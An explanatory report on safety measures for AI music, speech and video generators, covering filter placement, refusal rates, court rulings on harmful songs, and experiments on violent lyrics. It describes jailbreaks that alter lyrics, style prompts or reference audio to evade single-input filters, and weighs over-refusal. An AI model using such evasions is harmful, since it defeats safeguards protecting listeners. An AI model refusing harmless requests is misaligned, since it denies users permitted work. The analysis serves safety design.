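# Safety tuning of AI music, audio and video generators, where harm lies in lyrics, melody and emotional tone

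## How songs, speech and video are generated, and where safety measures act

Safety tuning is training that makes a generative model less likely to produce harmful output. Developers worked out most of its methods on text chatbots. Song generators turn lyrics and a style description into a recording with vocals, text-to-speech systems read a script aloud, and video generators produce moving pictures, often with a soundtrack. In these media, harm can lie in the words, as it does in text, but also in the tune, the tone of voice, or the way these fit together. Companies also add safety filters around the tuned model, which are separate programs that check a request or an output and can block it.

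AI has been able to generate full songs of usable quality for only a few years. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026), commercial services offered this first and open models followed in 2025. The early commercial services Suno and Udio launched without technical reports, so any explanation of how song generators work has to rely on systems whose makers did publish.

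### From a request to a recording

Suppose a user wants a song for their grandmother's eightieth birthday. They type eight lines of lyrics about her garden and add a separate style prompt, which describes the genre, mood, voice and instruments: "warm acoustic folk, female singer, fingerpicked guitar". *SongGen* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that accepts lyrics and a style prompt like these, along with an optional three-second clip of a voice to imitate.

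The first step turns each input into numbers. SongGen splits the lyrics into phoneme-like units from a vocabulary of 6,681, and a small encoder extracts information about their pronunciation. When Liu and colleagues tried a word-based tokeniser instead, the rate of wrongly sung phonemes rose from about 43% to 55%. A ready-made language model encodes the style prompt, and a music-recognition model encodes the voice clip. Because the generator works from something close to the sound of the lyrics, a safety filter that matches spellings checks a different form of the lyrics from the one the generator uses.

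Next the generator predicts the recording in compressed form. The compressed form comes from a neural codec, a pair of networks in which one compresses sound into a short code and the other restores it. SongGen's codec cuts sound into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with eight numbers, called audio tokens, each pointing to an entry in a table of 1,024. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. A second of music therefore takes 400 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes 12,000. SongGen predicts them from left to right, much as a chatbot predicts words, and draws on the encoded lyrics, style and voice at every step. A staggered schedule lets it predict eight tokens at a time, so the clip takes about 1,500 steps. SongGen chooses tokens partly at random at each step, so the same birthday request gives a different song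 on every run. Liu and colleagues generated each test item five times and averaged the results.

The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform, which is the grandmother's song. Its lyrics may not quite match what the user typed, because the voice competes with the accompaniment. In SongGen's best single-track version, about 41% of phonemes were wrong when measured by automatic transcription. Liu and colleagues think this overstates the error rate, because transcription software also makes mistakes on singing. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that developers have since begun training models specifically not to invent lyrics.

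Many generators use denoising instead of left-to-right prediction. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song et al., 2026) compresses stereo sound into 25 lists of 64 numbers per second. Its model starts from random noise of the same shape and removes it in four to eight passes, each updating the whole excerpt. It learned to do this by training on real recordings to which the developers had added noise. In principle, a monitor could interrupt a left-to-right generator halfway through a harmful verse, but a denoising generator produces little that anyone could check before the last passes.

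Gong and colleagues also put a language model in front of the denoiser as a planner. It expands a short request into tempo, key, structure and, where needed, lyrics. The birthday user could therefore have typed a single sentence and received a song whose lyrics no human had read. Google's Lyria 3 also returns lyrics as text along with the audio (Google DeepMind, 2026).

### Speech, listening and video

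A text-to-speech system has less to generate because the script supplies the words. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents a system that copies a voice from three seconds of audio or builds a new one from a written description. The user can also control the pitch, pace, stress, loudness and emotion of the speech, much of which the script doesn't specify. In the speech model of *AffectCodec* (2026), a first stream of audio tokens encodes coarse linguistic structure and overall intonation, and later streams add finer acoustic detail and emotional variation. Two readings of the same sentence can therefore have very different tokens.

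An audio-language model takes in sound and produces text or speech. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual design as having three parts: an encoder that turns sound into numbers, a projector that maps those numbers into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Models that answer in speech need another component to produce the sound.

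These models often behave as though they had received only a transcript. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the rest of the sound is lost. The researchers attached five different encoders in turn to the same small language model. They compared the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a recording with the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output to show how much information is available there. With the strongest encoder, the probe classified 97% of the instrument sounds in the NSynth collection correctly, while the model answered 14% correctly. On CREMA-D, a set of emotional speech recordings, the scores were 59% and 28%. Further probes could still recover the information at the language model's last layer, and retraining only the few weights that select the answer letter raised the model's accuracy by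 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder. The model therefore had the acoustic information but failed to turn it into an answer. The gap for instruments is probably an extreme case, because the training mixture covered speech, everyday sounds and emotion but included no music task.

Models that interpret audio and models that generate songs fail in different ways. An audio-interpreting model fails when it misses a threatening tone of voice, or when it gives a harmful answer to a spoken question that it would have refused in writing. It usually answers in text, which researchers can grade with tools made for chatbots. A song generator fails when it turns harmful lyrics into a song. SongGen, for example, outputs audio tokens, and its published training includes nothing that teaches it to refuse, so it will try to turn cruel lyrics into a good song. Any refusal has to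 come from a filter or from a language model that plans the song beforehand. A good safety score for an audio-interpreting model is therefore weak evidence that a song generator is safe, although developers can use the first kind of model to check the second kind's output.

Video generators add a second stream. Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), in *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*, distinguish models that produce picture and sound together from models that take one as given and generate the other, such as footsteps for a silent clip of someone walking on gravel. In both cases, picture and sound must match in content and timing. Sharma and colleagues treat this match as a property of the pair, so a clip can fail even if its picture and soundtrack are each convincing. If a model generated each stream from the prompt alone, the two would match only in the details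 the prompt specified, so joint systems connect them during generation. Harm can also come from the combination, as when cheering accompanies footage of a car accident.

### What carries the harm

Words are the most familiar source of harm. Lyrics that mock a named classmate's stammer are unkind even without music, and changing the tune doesn't make them less so.

Music can do harm without words. An instrumental version of a banned party's marching song has no lyrics for a text filter to check, but listeners who know the tune will recognise it.

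Delivery and affect (the feeling a recording expresses or arouses) are also separate from the words and the music. A synthetic voice that reads "Well done, Anna" with a sneer turns a compliment into an insult, even though the script is harmless and there is no music.

Some recordings are harmful only because of how their parts combine. For example, a song of condolence for flood victims might have kind, sincere lyrics but be set to a circus march and sung by someone who can barely stop laughing. The lyrics, march and laughter are each harmless alone, but together they ridicule the bereaved. A system that scored lyrics, music and voice separately would pass every part of this song. Adding more detectors of the same sort would not help, since none of them would measure how the parts relate.

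### Six points at which a measure can act

The path from training to audience offers six places to intervene. They differ mainly in what material is available there.

| Point | What it works on | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recordings, lyrics and captions collected before training | Harmful combinations of harmless material |
| Tuning | The model's behaviour on chosen examples | Kinds of harm missing from those examples |
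| Request filter | What the user typed, including the style prompt | Everything that arises during generation |
| Lyric filter | The complete lyrics, whoever wrote them | Tune, delivery, and words the model sings wrongly |
| Check of the finished recording | The sound itself, or only a transcript of it | With a transcript, tune and delivery; in both cases, the later use |
| Action after publication | The recording with its title, audience and complaints | Copies elsewhere, and harm already done |

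**Training data.** Liu and colleagues began with 8,000 hours of music and kept about 2,000. They removed clips with faint vocals or accompaniment, clips on which two transcription programs disagreed too much, and clips that matched their captions poorly. These filters all check for quality, not harm. A developer could add a filter for harmful content, but evidence from image generators suggests that it would not fully prevent harmful output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that generators trained on data with every detected unsafe image removed still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 23.1% when the training set consisted of real rather than synthetic pictures. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to compose unsafe content from individually safe images. Song generators have at least as much room to recombine safe material, since a verse can be cruel without containing a cruel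 word, but an experiment on images cannot show how often that would happen.

**Tuning.** Developers of song generators already tune their models after the main training run, mainly to improve musical quality. For example, the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. Music experts ranked about 2,000 pairs for this training, on criteria such as musicality and vocal performance. The same method could in principle train a model to favour harmless songs over harmful ones.

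Tuning and the choice of training data have an advantage over every later measure because their effects remain in the model when someone downloads it. ACE-Step 1.5 runs on a home computer with less than four gigabytes of graphics memory, without any company's filter. But users can also adapt it to their own style with a few songs, and this further training may weaken safety even when the new material is harmless. *No Safe Dose* found that training on exclusively safe data raised the unsafe rate of every image generator it tested. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training data also caused substantial safety losses in models that take audio as input, although those models still responded to a written safety instruction at the time of use.

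**Request filter.** A common design compares the request with a list of forbidden ideas. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the general form for image generators. An encoder turns a prompt *p* into a list of numbers *f(p)*, and the filter discards the prompt if some entry *p\** on a list of unsafe prompts lies closer than a threshold τ:

discard *p* if distance(*f(p)*, *f(p\*)*) < τ for at least one *p\** on the list; otherwise allow it.

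A larger τ catches more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them. This is common with songs, since a murder ballad resembles a threat and a lament for a suicide resembles encouragement. The filter also runs before the song exists, so it cannot check the finished audio. OpenAI therefore describes two layers for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0. The first refuses requests before they reach the generator, and the second monitors both the generator's inputs and the images it produces.

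The **lyric filter** has to run after the planner and before the singing, because the planner may write the lyrics. A request filter cannot replace it for the same reason. The lyric filter can check the complete text, which helps because a verse can change the meaning of the line before it. However, it checks only the text, and SongGen's error rate shows that the performance can differ from the text.

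**A check of the finished recording** is the first that can examine tune, voice and words together, but it may not use all three. OpenAI said the classifiers for its video generator Sora 2 examined video frames and audio transcripts, among other things, and a transcript of the flood song would read as an expression of sympathy. Transcription of singing is also error-prone, though a generator that outputs the vocals separately from the accompaniment, as *SongCreator* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does, would at least remove interference from the instruments. An audio-language model could examine the sound directly, but with the weakness that Jo and colleagues measured. With live speech, the listener hears the opening long before there is a finished recording to check, since a system such as Qwen3-TTS can send out its first sound after 97 milliseconds.

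After publication, a platform can monitor how people use a recording, which sometimes determines whether it is harmful. For example, a sarcastic birthday song among friends becomes harassment when a stranger posts it under the victim's name. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* mentions automated and human monitoring of the public feed and takedown requests from creators. These measures cover only what people post on the platform itself.

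### Refusals, rates and jailbreaks

A refusal is when the system declines a request, whether through the model or a filter. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content.

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless song requests, the system refuses 70 of the harmful ones, produces a harmful song for 18, and produces something innocuous for the other 12, perhaps because the planner softened the lyrics. The unsafe rate is 18%, although 30% of the harmful requests were not refused, and a study that counts only refusals will miss this difference. The system also blocks nine of the harmless requests, so the over-refusal rate is 9%.

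When few requests are harmful, blocking 9% of the harmless ones can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 real requests are harmful. At the same rates, the system would let through 180 harmful songs and rightly refuse 700 requests, but it would also block 8,910 of the 99,000 harmless ones. About 93% of all refusals would then be of harmless requests.

Because each run gives a different song, repeating a harmful request raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, a user who tried five times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of succeeding at least once. A test that generates one song per request will understate what a patient user can get.

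A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its training or filters are meant to block. Researchers usually measure one by running the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once in altered form. If the alteration raised the number of harmful songs in the imagined test from 18 to 45 out of 100, the unsafe rate under that jailbreak would be 45%. In a song generator, the alteration can be in the lyrics, the style prompt or a reference recording, and a filter that checks only one of these can't detect changes in the others.

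These rates all depend on who or what judges the recordings. A program that grades transcripts would count the flood song as safe, and so would a person who only read the lyrics. The reported unsafe rate would then be too low, and readers couldn't tell from the figure by how much.

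## Rules and rulings on when a song is harmful

Developers need examples of harmful and harmless songs to tune a song generator for safety, and the people who sort those examples need a written standard. Courts and platform moderators have already applied such standards to real songs. Their decisions depended heavily on who was singing, who was listening and what was happening around them. A song generator has little of this information when it receives a request, so the rulings are more useful for deciding what a standard must cover than for working out how a machine could apply it.

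### A drill track and a veiled threat

Drill is a subgenre of rap that is popular among young Black people in London. Its performers often describe local street violence in the first person. In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta, which owns Instagram, to review every post containing the track, because they feared it would provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta removed the clip. After the user appealed, an ordinary moderator found nothing wrong with the clip and restored it. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again.

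In *UK drill music* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them, ordered the company to restore the post. The case concerned Meta's ban on veiled threats, which don't spell out the violence. Meta's internal guidance requires two signals before a moderator can call something a veiled threat. The primary signal is something in the content, such as a reference to a past act of violence. The secondary signal is confirmation from the target or someone with local knowledge that the content is threatening. Meta treated the lyrics' reference to a 2017 shooting as the primary signal and the police's opinion as the secondary one.

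The Board agreed about the first signal but thought the evidence for the second was too weak to treat a reference to a shooting five years earlier as a present danger. Earlier lyrics that had led to violence, or a complaint from the person supposedly under threat, would have strengthened the case, but Meta had neither. The full track was also still available on streaming services, and the Board had seen no evidence that it had led to any violence.

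By then the decision had led Meta's staff to remove 52 other posts containing the track, and an automatic matching system had removed another 112. Meta also disabled and later deleted Chinx (OS)'s own account.

The Board also asked the police how often they made such requests. The police first reported 286 requests to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, of which 255 led to removals. In January 2023, after the Board had published its decision, they corrected these figures to 992 requests and 879 removals, which is still a removal rate of about 89%. Every request concerned drill, so a developer who used these removals as training labels would teach a model that drill is dangerous.

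### Songs on the radio during a genocide

Simon Bikindi was a famous Rwandan singer. In 1994, while militias were killing members of the Tutsi minority, the radio station RTLM repeatedly played three of his songs. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) charged him with crimes including direct and public incitement to commit genocide.

In *The Prosecutor v. Simon Bikindi* (2008), the judges treated the words of a song like those of a speech and accepted that a song could in principle amount to incitement. The law required a direct appeal to commit genocide, which could be implicit but had to be more than a vague suggestion. The judges decided whether a message met this test mainly from its context: the language and culture, the author's political ties, the audience, and how that audience understood the message.

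The judges found that Bikindi had written two of the three songs to encourage ethnic hatred: "Nanga Abahutu", which means "I Hate the Hutu", and "Bene Sebahinzi", whose title refers to the descendants of farmers. They did not find it proven that he had written them to incite killing, and there was no evidence that he had any part in the 1994 broadcasts. According to the summary read out in court by the ICTR, none of the three songs was direct and public incitement to genocide. Bikindi was sentenced to 15 years in prison for using loudspeakers on a road in June 1994 to call on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi. UN News' *Rwandan singer sentenced to prison by UN tribunal for inciting genocide* (2008) attributed the conviction to his "songs and speeches", but he was not convicted for the songs. The judges also acquitted him of persecution, as the International Crimes Database's *The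 Prosecutor v. Simon Bikindi* records, because prosecutors had not shown that he helped to spread the songs in 1994.

Bikindi entered the third song, "Twasezereye", in a 1987 competition for the 25th anniversary of Rwandan independence, and a jury of six chose it. One of the jurors later testified as an expert for the prosecution that the song's historical references invited listeners to hate and kill. He said he had had reservations in 1987, but the other five jurors outvoted him. In March 1994 an RTLM speaker played the song and urged listeners to identify a disguised enemy. The jury in 1987 could not have taken that broadcast into account.

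Witnesses called the songs catchy and said they made people want to dance, and the defence argued that people listen to songs mainly for melody and rhythm. The judges replied that they were less interested in the score than in the lyrics, and that the songs' popularity, if anything, strengthened the prosecution's case about their impact. They treated the music as a means of spreading the lyrics and did not ask whether the tunes had a meaning of their own.

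### Tunes that carry meaning without words

Far-right music can break several German laws. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2012), listed seven offences that a performance might involve, from incitement to hatred to insulting a religion. One of them, section 86a of the criminal code, forbids the public use of symbols of banned organisations. Trips-Hebert (2021), in *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen*, reviews how courts have applied it. The lyrics of the Horst Wessel song, the Nazi party's anthem, are a banned symbol even without the melody. In 1987 a court in Oldenburg ruled that the melody alone is one too, so a band could commit an offence by playing the tune in public without singing.

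The same rule can apply to little-known songs and to parts of songs. In 2012 a court in Lüneburg applied it to a Hitler Youth song that the public might not have recognised. In *2 BvR 2202/08*, a case before Germany's constitutional court, a man had worn a T-shirt printed with a slightly altered phrase from the Horst Wessel lyrics. He argued that a song consists of words and a melody and that he had used only a few of the words, but Trips-Hebert counts the T-shirt as a forbidden use.

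Altered versions are harder to judge. The law also covers symbols that people could mistake for the original. According to HRRS, an online journal of criminal law, the Federal Court of Justice requires that an average observer who doesn't look closely could confuse the two, and a few shared features aren't enough. Under this test, the Horst Wessel tune with a few added ornaments would probably still be illegal, while a new march that borrows one short phrase probably would not be.

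Section 86a is unusually easy to turn into a filter because it covers specific organisations' symbols. A developer could list the banned tunes and compare each finished recording with them. But the list would miss melodies that have acquired a hateful meaning without belonging to such an organisation.

"L'amour toujours", by the Italian DJ Gigi D'Agostino, is a party hit about love. In May 2024 a video showed young people outside a bar on the island of Sylt singing new words to its tune, demanding that foreigners leave Germany. The German broadcaster DW described the words as racist, and the video caused a national scandal. The song's use by the far right was older. DW's *Harmlosigkeit als rechtsextreme Strategie* (2024) cites the Amadeu Antonio Foundation, which had counted the song as part of the soundtrack of a new generation of right-wing extremists since 2023. For anyone who knows the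 chant, the tune alone may now bring it to mind.

German prosecutors took little action over the chant and none over the tune. According to Hubenko's *Germany* (2025), they dropped the case against two men and a woman because the slogans did not amount to incitement to hatred. They charged only a 26-year-old man, who had raised his arm in a greeting and mimed a Hitler moustache, and set a €2,500 payment to charity as a condition of his probation. In a separate case, an unidentified police officer had allegedly given a Nazi salute while dancing to the song at a castle party. Prosecutors investigated the salute, not the choice of music, and closed the case in November 2024 (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Verdacht des Verwendens von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen in Hohnstein*, 2024).

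A filter that blocked the melody of "L'amour toujours" would stop the far-right chant sung to it, but would also block wedding bands that wanted the original song. A filter that checked only the lyrics would catch the chant but allow an instrumental version made for a far-right rally. Neither filter is right for everyone, because whether the melody is a far-right signal depends on where it is played.

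### Six difficulties

A standard for judging whether a song is harmful must account for at least six difficulties: the singer's persona, depiction, coded reference, irony, audience and occasion, and genre convention.

The "I" in a song may not be the singer. Drill performers boast about violence partly because audiences expect it, and experts told the Board that factual claims in the lyrics are hard to verify. Bikindi said he had meant "Nanga Abahutu" as a patriot's rebuke, like smacking a small child to stop it misbehaving. The judges could check this against his other work, including a series of eight war songs from 1991, and they didn't believe him. The voice in a generated song belongs to nobody, so only the user's views matter, and a request for a ballad sung by a jealous husband doesn't show what the user thinks of jealous husbands.

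**Depiction and endorsement.** A song can describe a crime without approving of it. Mitsch's *Das Donaulied* (2020) discusses an old German drinking song with a few lines that appear to make light of a sexual assault. He concludes that criminal law doesn't cover the song and asks whether a new law is really necessary. Some performers already sing a softened version, which he thinks may explain why some people find the controversy exaggerated. A company could reasonably refuse to generate the original lines even though they are legal. But it would still have to tell them apart from a song that tells the same story from the victim's side, and the difference may lie in the tune or the delivery.

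**Coded reference.** Meta removed the drill track clip as a threat, but its reviewers had misread two of the words that made it sound like one. They took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". In the Bikindi case, the prosecution's experts explained that "I Hate the Hutu", a song by a Hutu, attacked Hutu who were friendly with Tutsi and called on other Hutu to unite against the Tutsi. A text filter would probably read the song literally and flag it as hatred of Hutu. The judges accepted that it called for unity against a common enemy and incited hatred. They also found that "peace" could mean driving out a mainly Tutsi rebel army and that "democracy" could mean rejecting a power-sharing agreement. Translators disagreed even on the literal wording of one line, which had cows with warts on their hearts in one version and cows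 eating cooked sorghum off basket lids in another.

Trips-Hebert reports that section 86a of the German Criminal Code covers neither English translations of Nazi slogans nor the numbers that extremists use in place of the slogans. A filter built on this law would miss codes that many moderators would want to catch.

**Irony.** In principle, section 86a applies even to jokes and criticism. Courts make an exception when the use of a symbol obviously and unambiguously expresses opposition to the organisation, as a crossed-out swastika does. In June 2026 the Bavarian Supreme Court confirmed that critical intent alone is not enough, in a case about a demonstrator's placard bearing a rune that the Nazis had used (BayObLG, *Verwendung der einfachen Sigrune als nationalsozialistisches Kennzeichen anlässlich einer Demonstration*, 2026). The test of obvious opposition is useful for generated songs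 because a judge can apply it without knowing what the user thinks. A parody of a march would pass if an ordinary listener could hear the mockery. But singers often express irony through their delivery, which a transcript leaves out, and a short clip may omit the verse that makes the joke clear.

**Audience and occasion.** Aktion Zivilcourage's *Das sieht verboten aus*, a leaflet for sports clubs, explains that listening to a banned song at home is an offence only if the neighbours can hear it too. It also matters who hears the song. After a football match in April 2014, two Dortmund supporters sang an antisemitic song within earshot of a group of Mainz fans, and German courts convicted them of incitement to hatred. The legal education site juraexamen.info remarked that the morally right result can be difficult to justify in law. The Sylt singers went unpunished for their chant, but the two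 cases differ in both words and audience, so comparing them can't show how much the audience counted. A generator has no information about whether its user will play a song alone or outside someone's house.

**Genre convention.** The Board treated drill's bravado as a reason to doubt that the threat was real, while the police sent requests about drill and no other genre. Genre can help someone judging a song to interpret a line, but it can also lead them to suspect a whole group of musicians.

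### A rule written for a machine

On the website Music Arena, users type a request, listen to songs from two generators and vote for the one they prefer. The paper about the site, *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025), describes how a language model first screens each request, with instructions to reject references to copyrighted music, culturally insensitive themes and explicit themes. Explicit themes include profanity that would be unusual for the style, so swearing is acceptable in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme.

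This rule is more sensible than a list of forbidden words, since the same word can be acceptable in one song but not in another. It is also short enough for a model to follow. But the only context it mentions is genre, and some mild, invented requests show how much that leaves out.

Suppose a user wants a lullaby for exhausted parents to sing at a party, in which the singer begs a baby to "bloody well go to sleep". The style is close to a nursery rhyme, which is a reason to remove the swear word, but the song is a joke among adults, and nobody there would mind. Kim and colleagues' rule refers to style and doesn't mention the audience, so it gives the model no guidance on which matters more.

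Another user asks for a heavy metal song that calls their neighbour Colin a "damned miser" because he hasn't returned a ladder. The request passes because swearing suits the genre and the profanity rule doesn't cover insults to a named person. The song might be harmless if Colin hears it in the pub and laughs, but harmful if he hears it through the wall every night for a month. A nursery rhyme without the swear word would also pass, though its sing-song tune might humiliate him more.

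A couple might ask for an instrumental version of "L'amour toujours" for their wedding. The model should reject this because the song is under copyright. It would refuse someone who wanted the track for a far-right rally for the same reason, so the tune's meaning would not affect either decision. With an old political march that was out of copyright, the result would depend on whether the model recognised the march from the request and considered it culturally insensitive.

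The model still has to accept or reject each of these requests. When the written rule doesn't settle one, the model will rely on what it learned in training, and a different model might decide differently. Kim and colleagues were using OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time of their paper, so switching to a newer model could change the standard without anyone editing the rule.

Like any request filter, the screening also misses lyrics written after the request has passed. For some generators on the site, GPT-4o writes the lyrics at that point, while others produce lyrics and audio together. A polite request for an angry metal song can therefore still produce swearing that was never checked. Users also have some control over how strict the rule is, because they choose the genre.

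### The case for narrow rules and the case for strict ones

People who want narrow rules argue that art is easy to misread and that mistakes mostly hurt people with little power to correct them. The Board quoted a United Nations expert on cultural rights who wrote that an artwork can have far more meanings than a factual statement, and that artists should be able to represent crimes without being accused of promoting them. The drill case shows how a mistake can harm an artist. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, presented music as the only way out for young, poor, Black men like Chinx (OS), who had started rapping after four years in prison. Meta told the Board that it errs on the side of removal when in doubt, and the Board objected that this gives the police more influence than their evidence justifies.

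*Verdict of Singer Simon Bikindi* (2008) reports that, in an earlier case, a free-speech organisation told the tribunal's appeal judges that hateful remarks are not incitement to genocide unless they encourage violence. The judges in Bikindi's trial drew a similar line between hatred and incitement. They also warned that failing to protect expression can help repressive governments, even though the songs in this case had been used to further a genocide.

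Supporters of stricter rules say that music gives a message more reach than plain speech does. Their best evidence also comes from the Bikindi trial. The judges found that the broadcasts amplified the genocide, given Rwanda's oral tradition and RTLM's popularity. One witness had heard people carrying machetes sing "Bene Sebahinzi", which they knew by heart. Another said he and other militiamen drank and listened to the songs before they went out to kill, and the judges believed him on this point despite doubts about his credibility. This testimony is serious evidence that the songs accompanied and encouraged violence, but it isn't enough to determine how much the melodies added, because RTLM was also broadcasting calls to kill and the witnesses couldn't compare events with and without the music.

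Some people also support strict rules even when nobody expects immediate violence. DW's article on far-right strategy describes groups that make funny videos and turn up at village festivals, where people aren't thinking about politics. A rule that covers only clear calls to violence will miss these tactics. After prosecutors dropped most of the Sylt case, Verfassungsblog's *Rechtsextremismus im Partybeat* (2025) argued that the prosecutors had overlooked the part of the incitement law that covers vilifying a group, and that their decision sent a worrying signal. Prosecutors could apply that part of the law without banning the tune.

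The claim about drill is weaker. City A.M.'s *Meta’s independent board overturns police requested music video ban* quotes the police argument that the video could contribute to offline harm. In its defence, Meta cited a report by the think tank Policy Exchange that linked about a quarter of London's gang murders to drill. Meta later acknowledged criticism of the report, including an open letter with 49 signatories, including criminologists, which said the report confused correlation with causation. The Board described the link between drill and violence as disputed.

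Neither approach works well for a song generator. The Board's test requires a target who feels threatened or someone who knows the neighbourhood, and neither is present when a user types a request, so almost no veiled threat would meet the test if a developer copied it literally. The German test requires only a banned symbol and a public use, and a filter can at least look for the symbol. But the filter would also stop a film-maker who wanted the Horst Wessel tune for a scene that condemns the Nazis, because the recording alone might not convey that condemnation. A developer could refuse listed tunes by default and give such users a way to explain their purpose, while judging most lyrics by whom they target and what they urge listeners to do. For a melody like "L'amour toujours", the useful evidence appears only once somebody plays it to an audience, so the decision has to fall mainly to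 the platforms that host the recording.

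## Experiments on what songs do to listeners

Witnesses in the Bikindi trial had heard his songs and the calls to kill on the same radio station, so they couldn't say what each had contributed. Psychologists can separate such effects on a smaller and much milder scale by randomly assigning listeners to songs that differ in one feature, such as the words, and comparing how the listeners feel or behave. A filter that checks only lyrics can catch most harm of this kind if the words account for most of the difference, but not if the music does.

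*A meta-analysis on the relationships between violent song lyrics and aggressive behavior* (Barlett and Kjærvik, 2025) distinguishes effects on behaviour, feelings, thoughts and physical arousal. The distinction is useful because a song can make people irritable without making them act on it.

### Hostile thoughts and feelings

In 2003 Anderson, Carnagey and Eubanks published five experiments on songs with violent lyrics. Some earlier studies had used songs with lyrics that were hard to make out, or had compared an exciting song with a dull one. Anderson's team used songs with clear lyrics and matched them for arousal. The violent songs consistently increased aggressive thoughts and hostile feelings, as Warburton, Mohi and colleagues report in *Violent and prosocial music* (2024).

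One test for aggressive thoughts asks people to fill in the missing letters of 98 words. Some can be completed with either a violent or a harmless word, such as "h_t", which could become "hit" or "hat". A larger share of violent answers suggests that violent ideas come to mind more easily. But the test doesn't measure behavior, so its results can't show that a song makes people behave aggressively. Anderson's team also used existing songs, which can differ in melody or voice even when they are equally exciting.

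### Taking the words out of a violent song

Brummert Lennings and Warburton (2011), in *The effect of auditory versus visual violent media exposure on aggressive behaviour*, measured behaviour and tried to separate the words from the music. They took three songs from different genres, all with violent lyrics and an aggressive sound, and digitally removed the lyrics from a second version of each. They also showed some participants a violent music video. The 194 participants fell into five groups:

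- lyrics, music and video
- lyrics and music
- music and video
- music only
- no music or video at all

Each participant then decided how much hot chilli sauce to give a stranger. In this test, the experimenters explain that the sauce is very hot and that the stranger dislikes hot food but must eat the whole portion. They weigh the portion and treat a larger one as more aggressive.

Every group that heard music served significantly more sauce than the group that heard nothing. The groups that heard lyrics also served significantly more than those that heard the same music without lyrics. Adding the video made no significant difference.

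The experiment is better evidence about lyrics than about musical tone, because participants heard either aggressive music or none. A cheerful tune might also have led to larger portions than silence did. The music-only group heard no voice, so part of the lyrics' apparent effect may have come from how they were sung, such as any shouting, which a filter that reads lyrics would not detect.

The paper later needed a correction. In May 2015 a Dutch journalist posted one of its graphs on Twitter because several groups of about 15 people appeared to have served exactly the same average amount. According to Retraction Watch (2015), someone had set up the analysis wrongly in the statistics software, which produced false averages for the individual songs. An independent reviewer appointed by Macquarie University considered this an honest mistake and found the overall results reliable. The new analysis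 still showed no significant difference between the three songs, so there is no sign that one unusually nasty song was responsible. The statistician Richard Gill asked for the original data but received only a reply from the university's research integrity office.

### The same words with gentle and angry music

Warburton and colleagues later wrote their own songs so they could change the words and the music independently. Their four experiments come closest to showing which part of a song affects listeners.

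In their first experiment, 88 students heard a pleasant pop song with one of four sets of lyrics. The singer and backing track stayed the same, but "sway and bend" in the harmless version became "prod and squeeze" in the mildest aggressive version, "hit and punch" in the next and "cut and slash" in the most violent. Students who heard any of the three aggressive versions served more hot sauce than those who heard the harmless one, and the mildest had about the same effect as the most violent. A filter that looked only for graphic words would have missed the mildest version.

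That difference was small. Warburton and colleagues measure it with partial eta squared, which compares the variation linked to one factor with the variation left unexplained:

ηₚ² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The effect size for aggressive compared with harmless lyrics was 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

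The second experiment varied both the lyrics and the musical tone. In the three sets of lyrics, the singer wanted to hurt "you", wanted to help "you", or was thinking about breakfast and an umbrella. Each set had an angry version, with distorted guitars and growled vocals, and a gentle one, with piano, softly brushed drums and a tender voice. The melody, chords and tempo stayed the same. The 105 participants were split into seven groups, six of which each heard one version while the seventh heard no music.

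Neither the lyrics nor the tone had a significant effect on how much hot sauce people served. They also made no difference in a second task, where participants could make a stranger lose a $10 payment by giving them impossible puzzles. Violent lyrics left people more hostile than kind lyrics did (ηₚ² = 0.12). The tone affected only how physically aroused people felt (ηₚ² = 0.08). The study found no sign that a gentle tone reduced the hostility caused by violent lyrics.

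In the fourth experiment, 120 people heard these songs while driving 3.5 kilometres in a simulator. Pedestrians stepped into the road to frustrate them. Two raters who didn't know which song was playing counted insults and flashes of the headlights, along with uses of the horn beyond a first warning. The averages per drive were:

| Lyrics | Angry music, growled vocals | Gentle music, soft vocals |
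|---|---|---|
| Violent | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| Neutral | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Kind | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The lyrics had a large effect on driving (ηₚ² = 0.23), but the tone had no significant effect. People who heard soft vocals about wanting to hurt somebody drove about as aggressively as people who heard the same words growled. Tone affected how hostile drivers felt, but less than the lyrics did. Most of the aggressive incidents involved the horn. Drivers varied greatly, so the averages don't describe a typical person.

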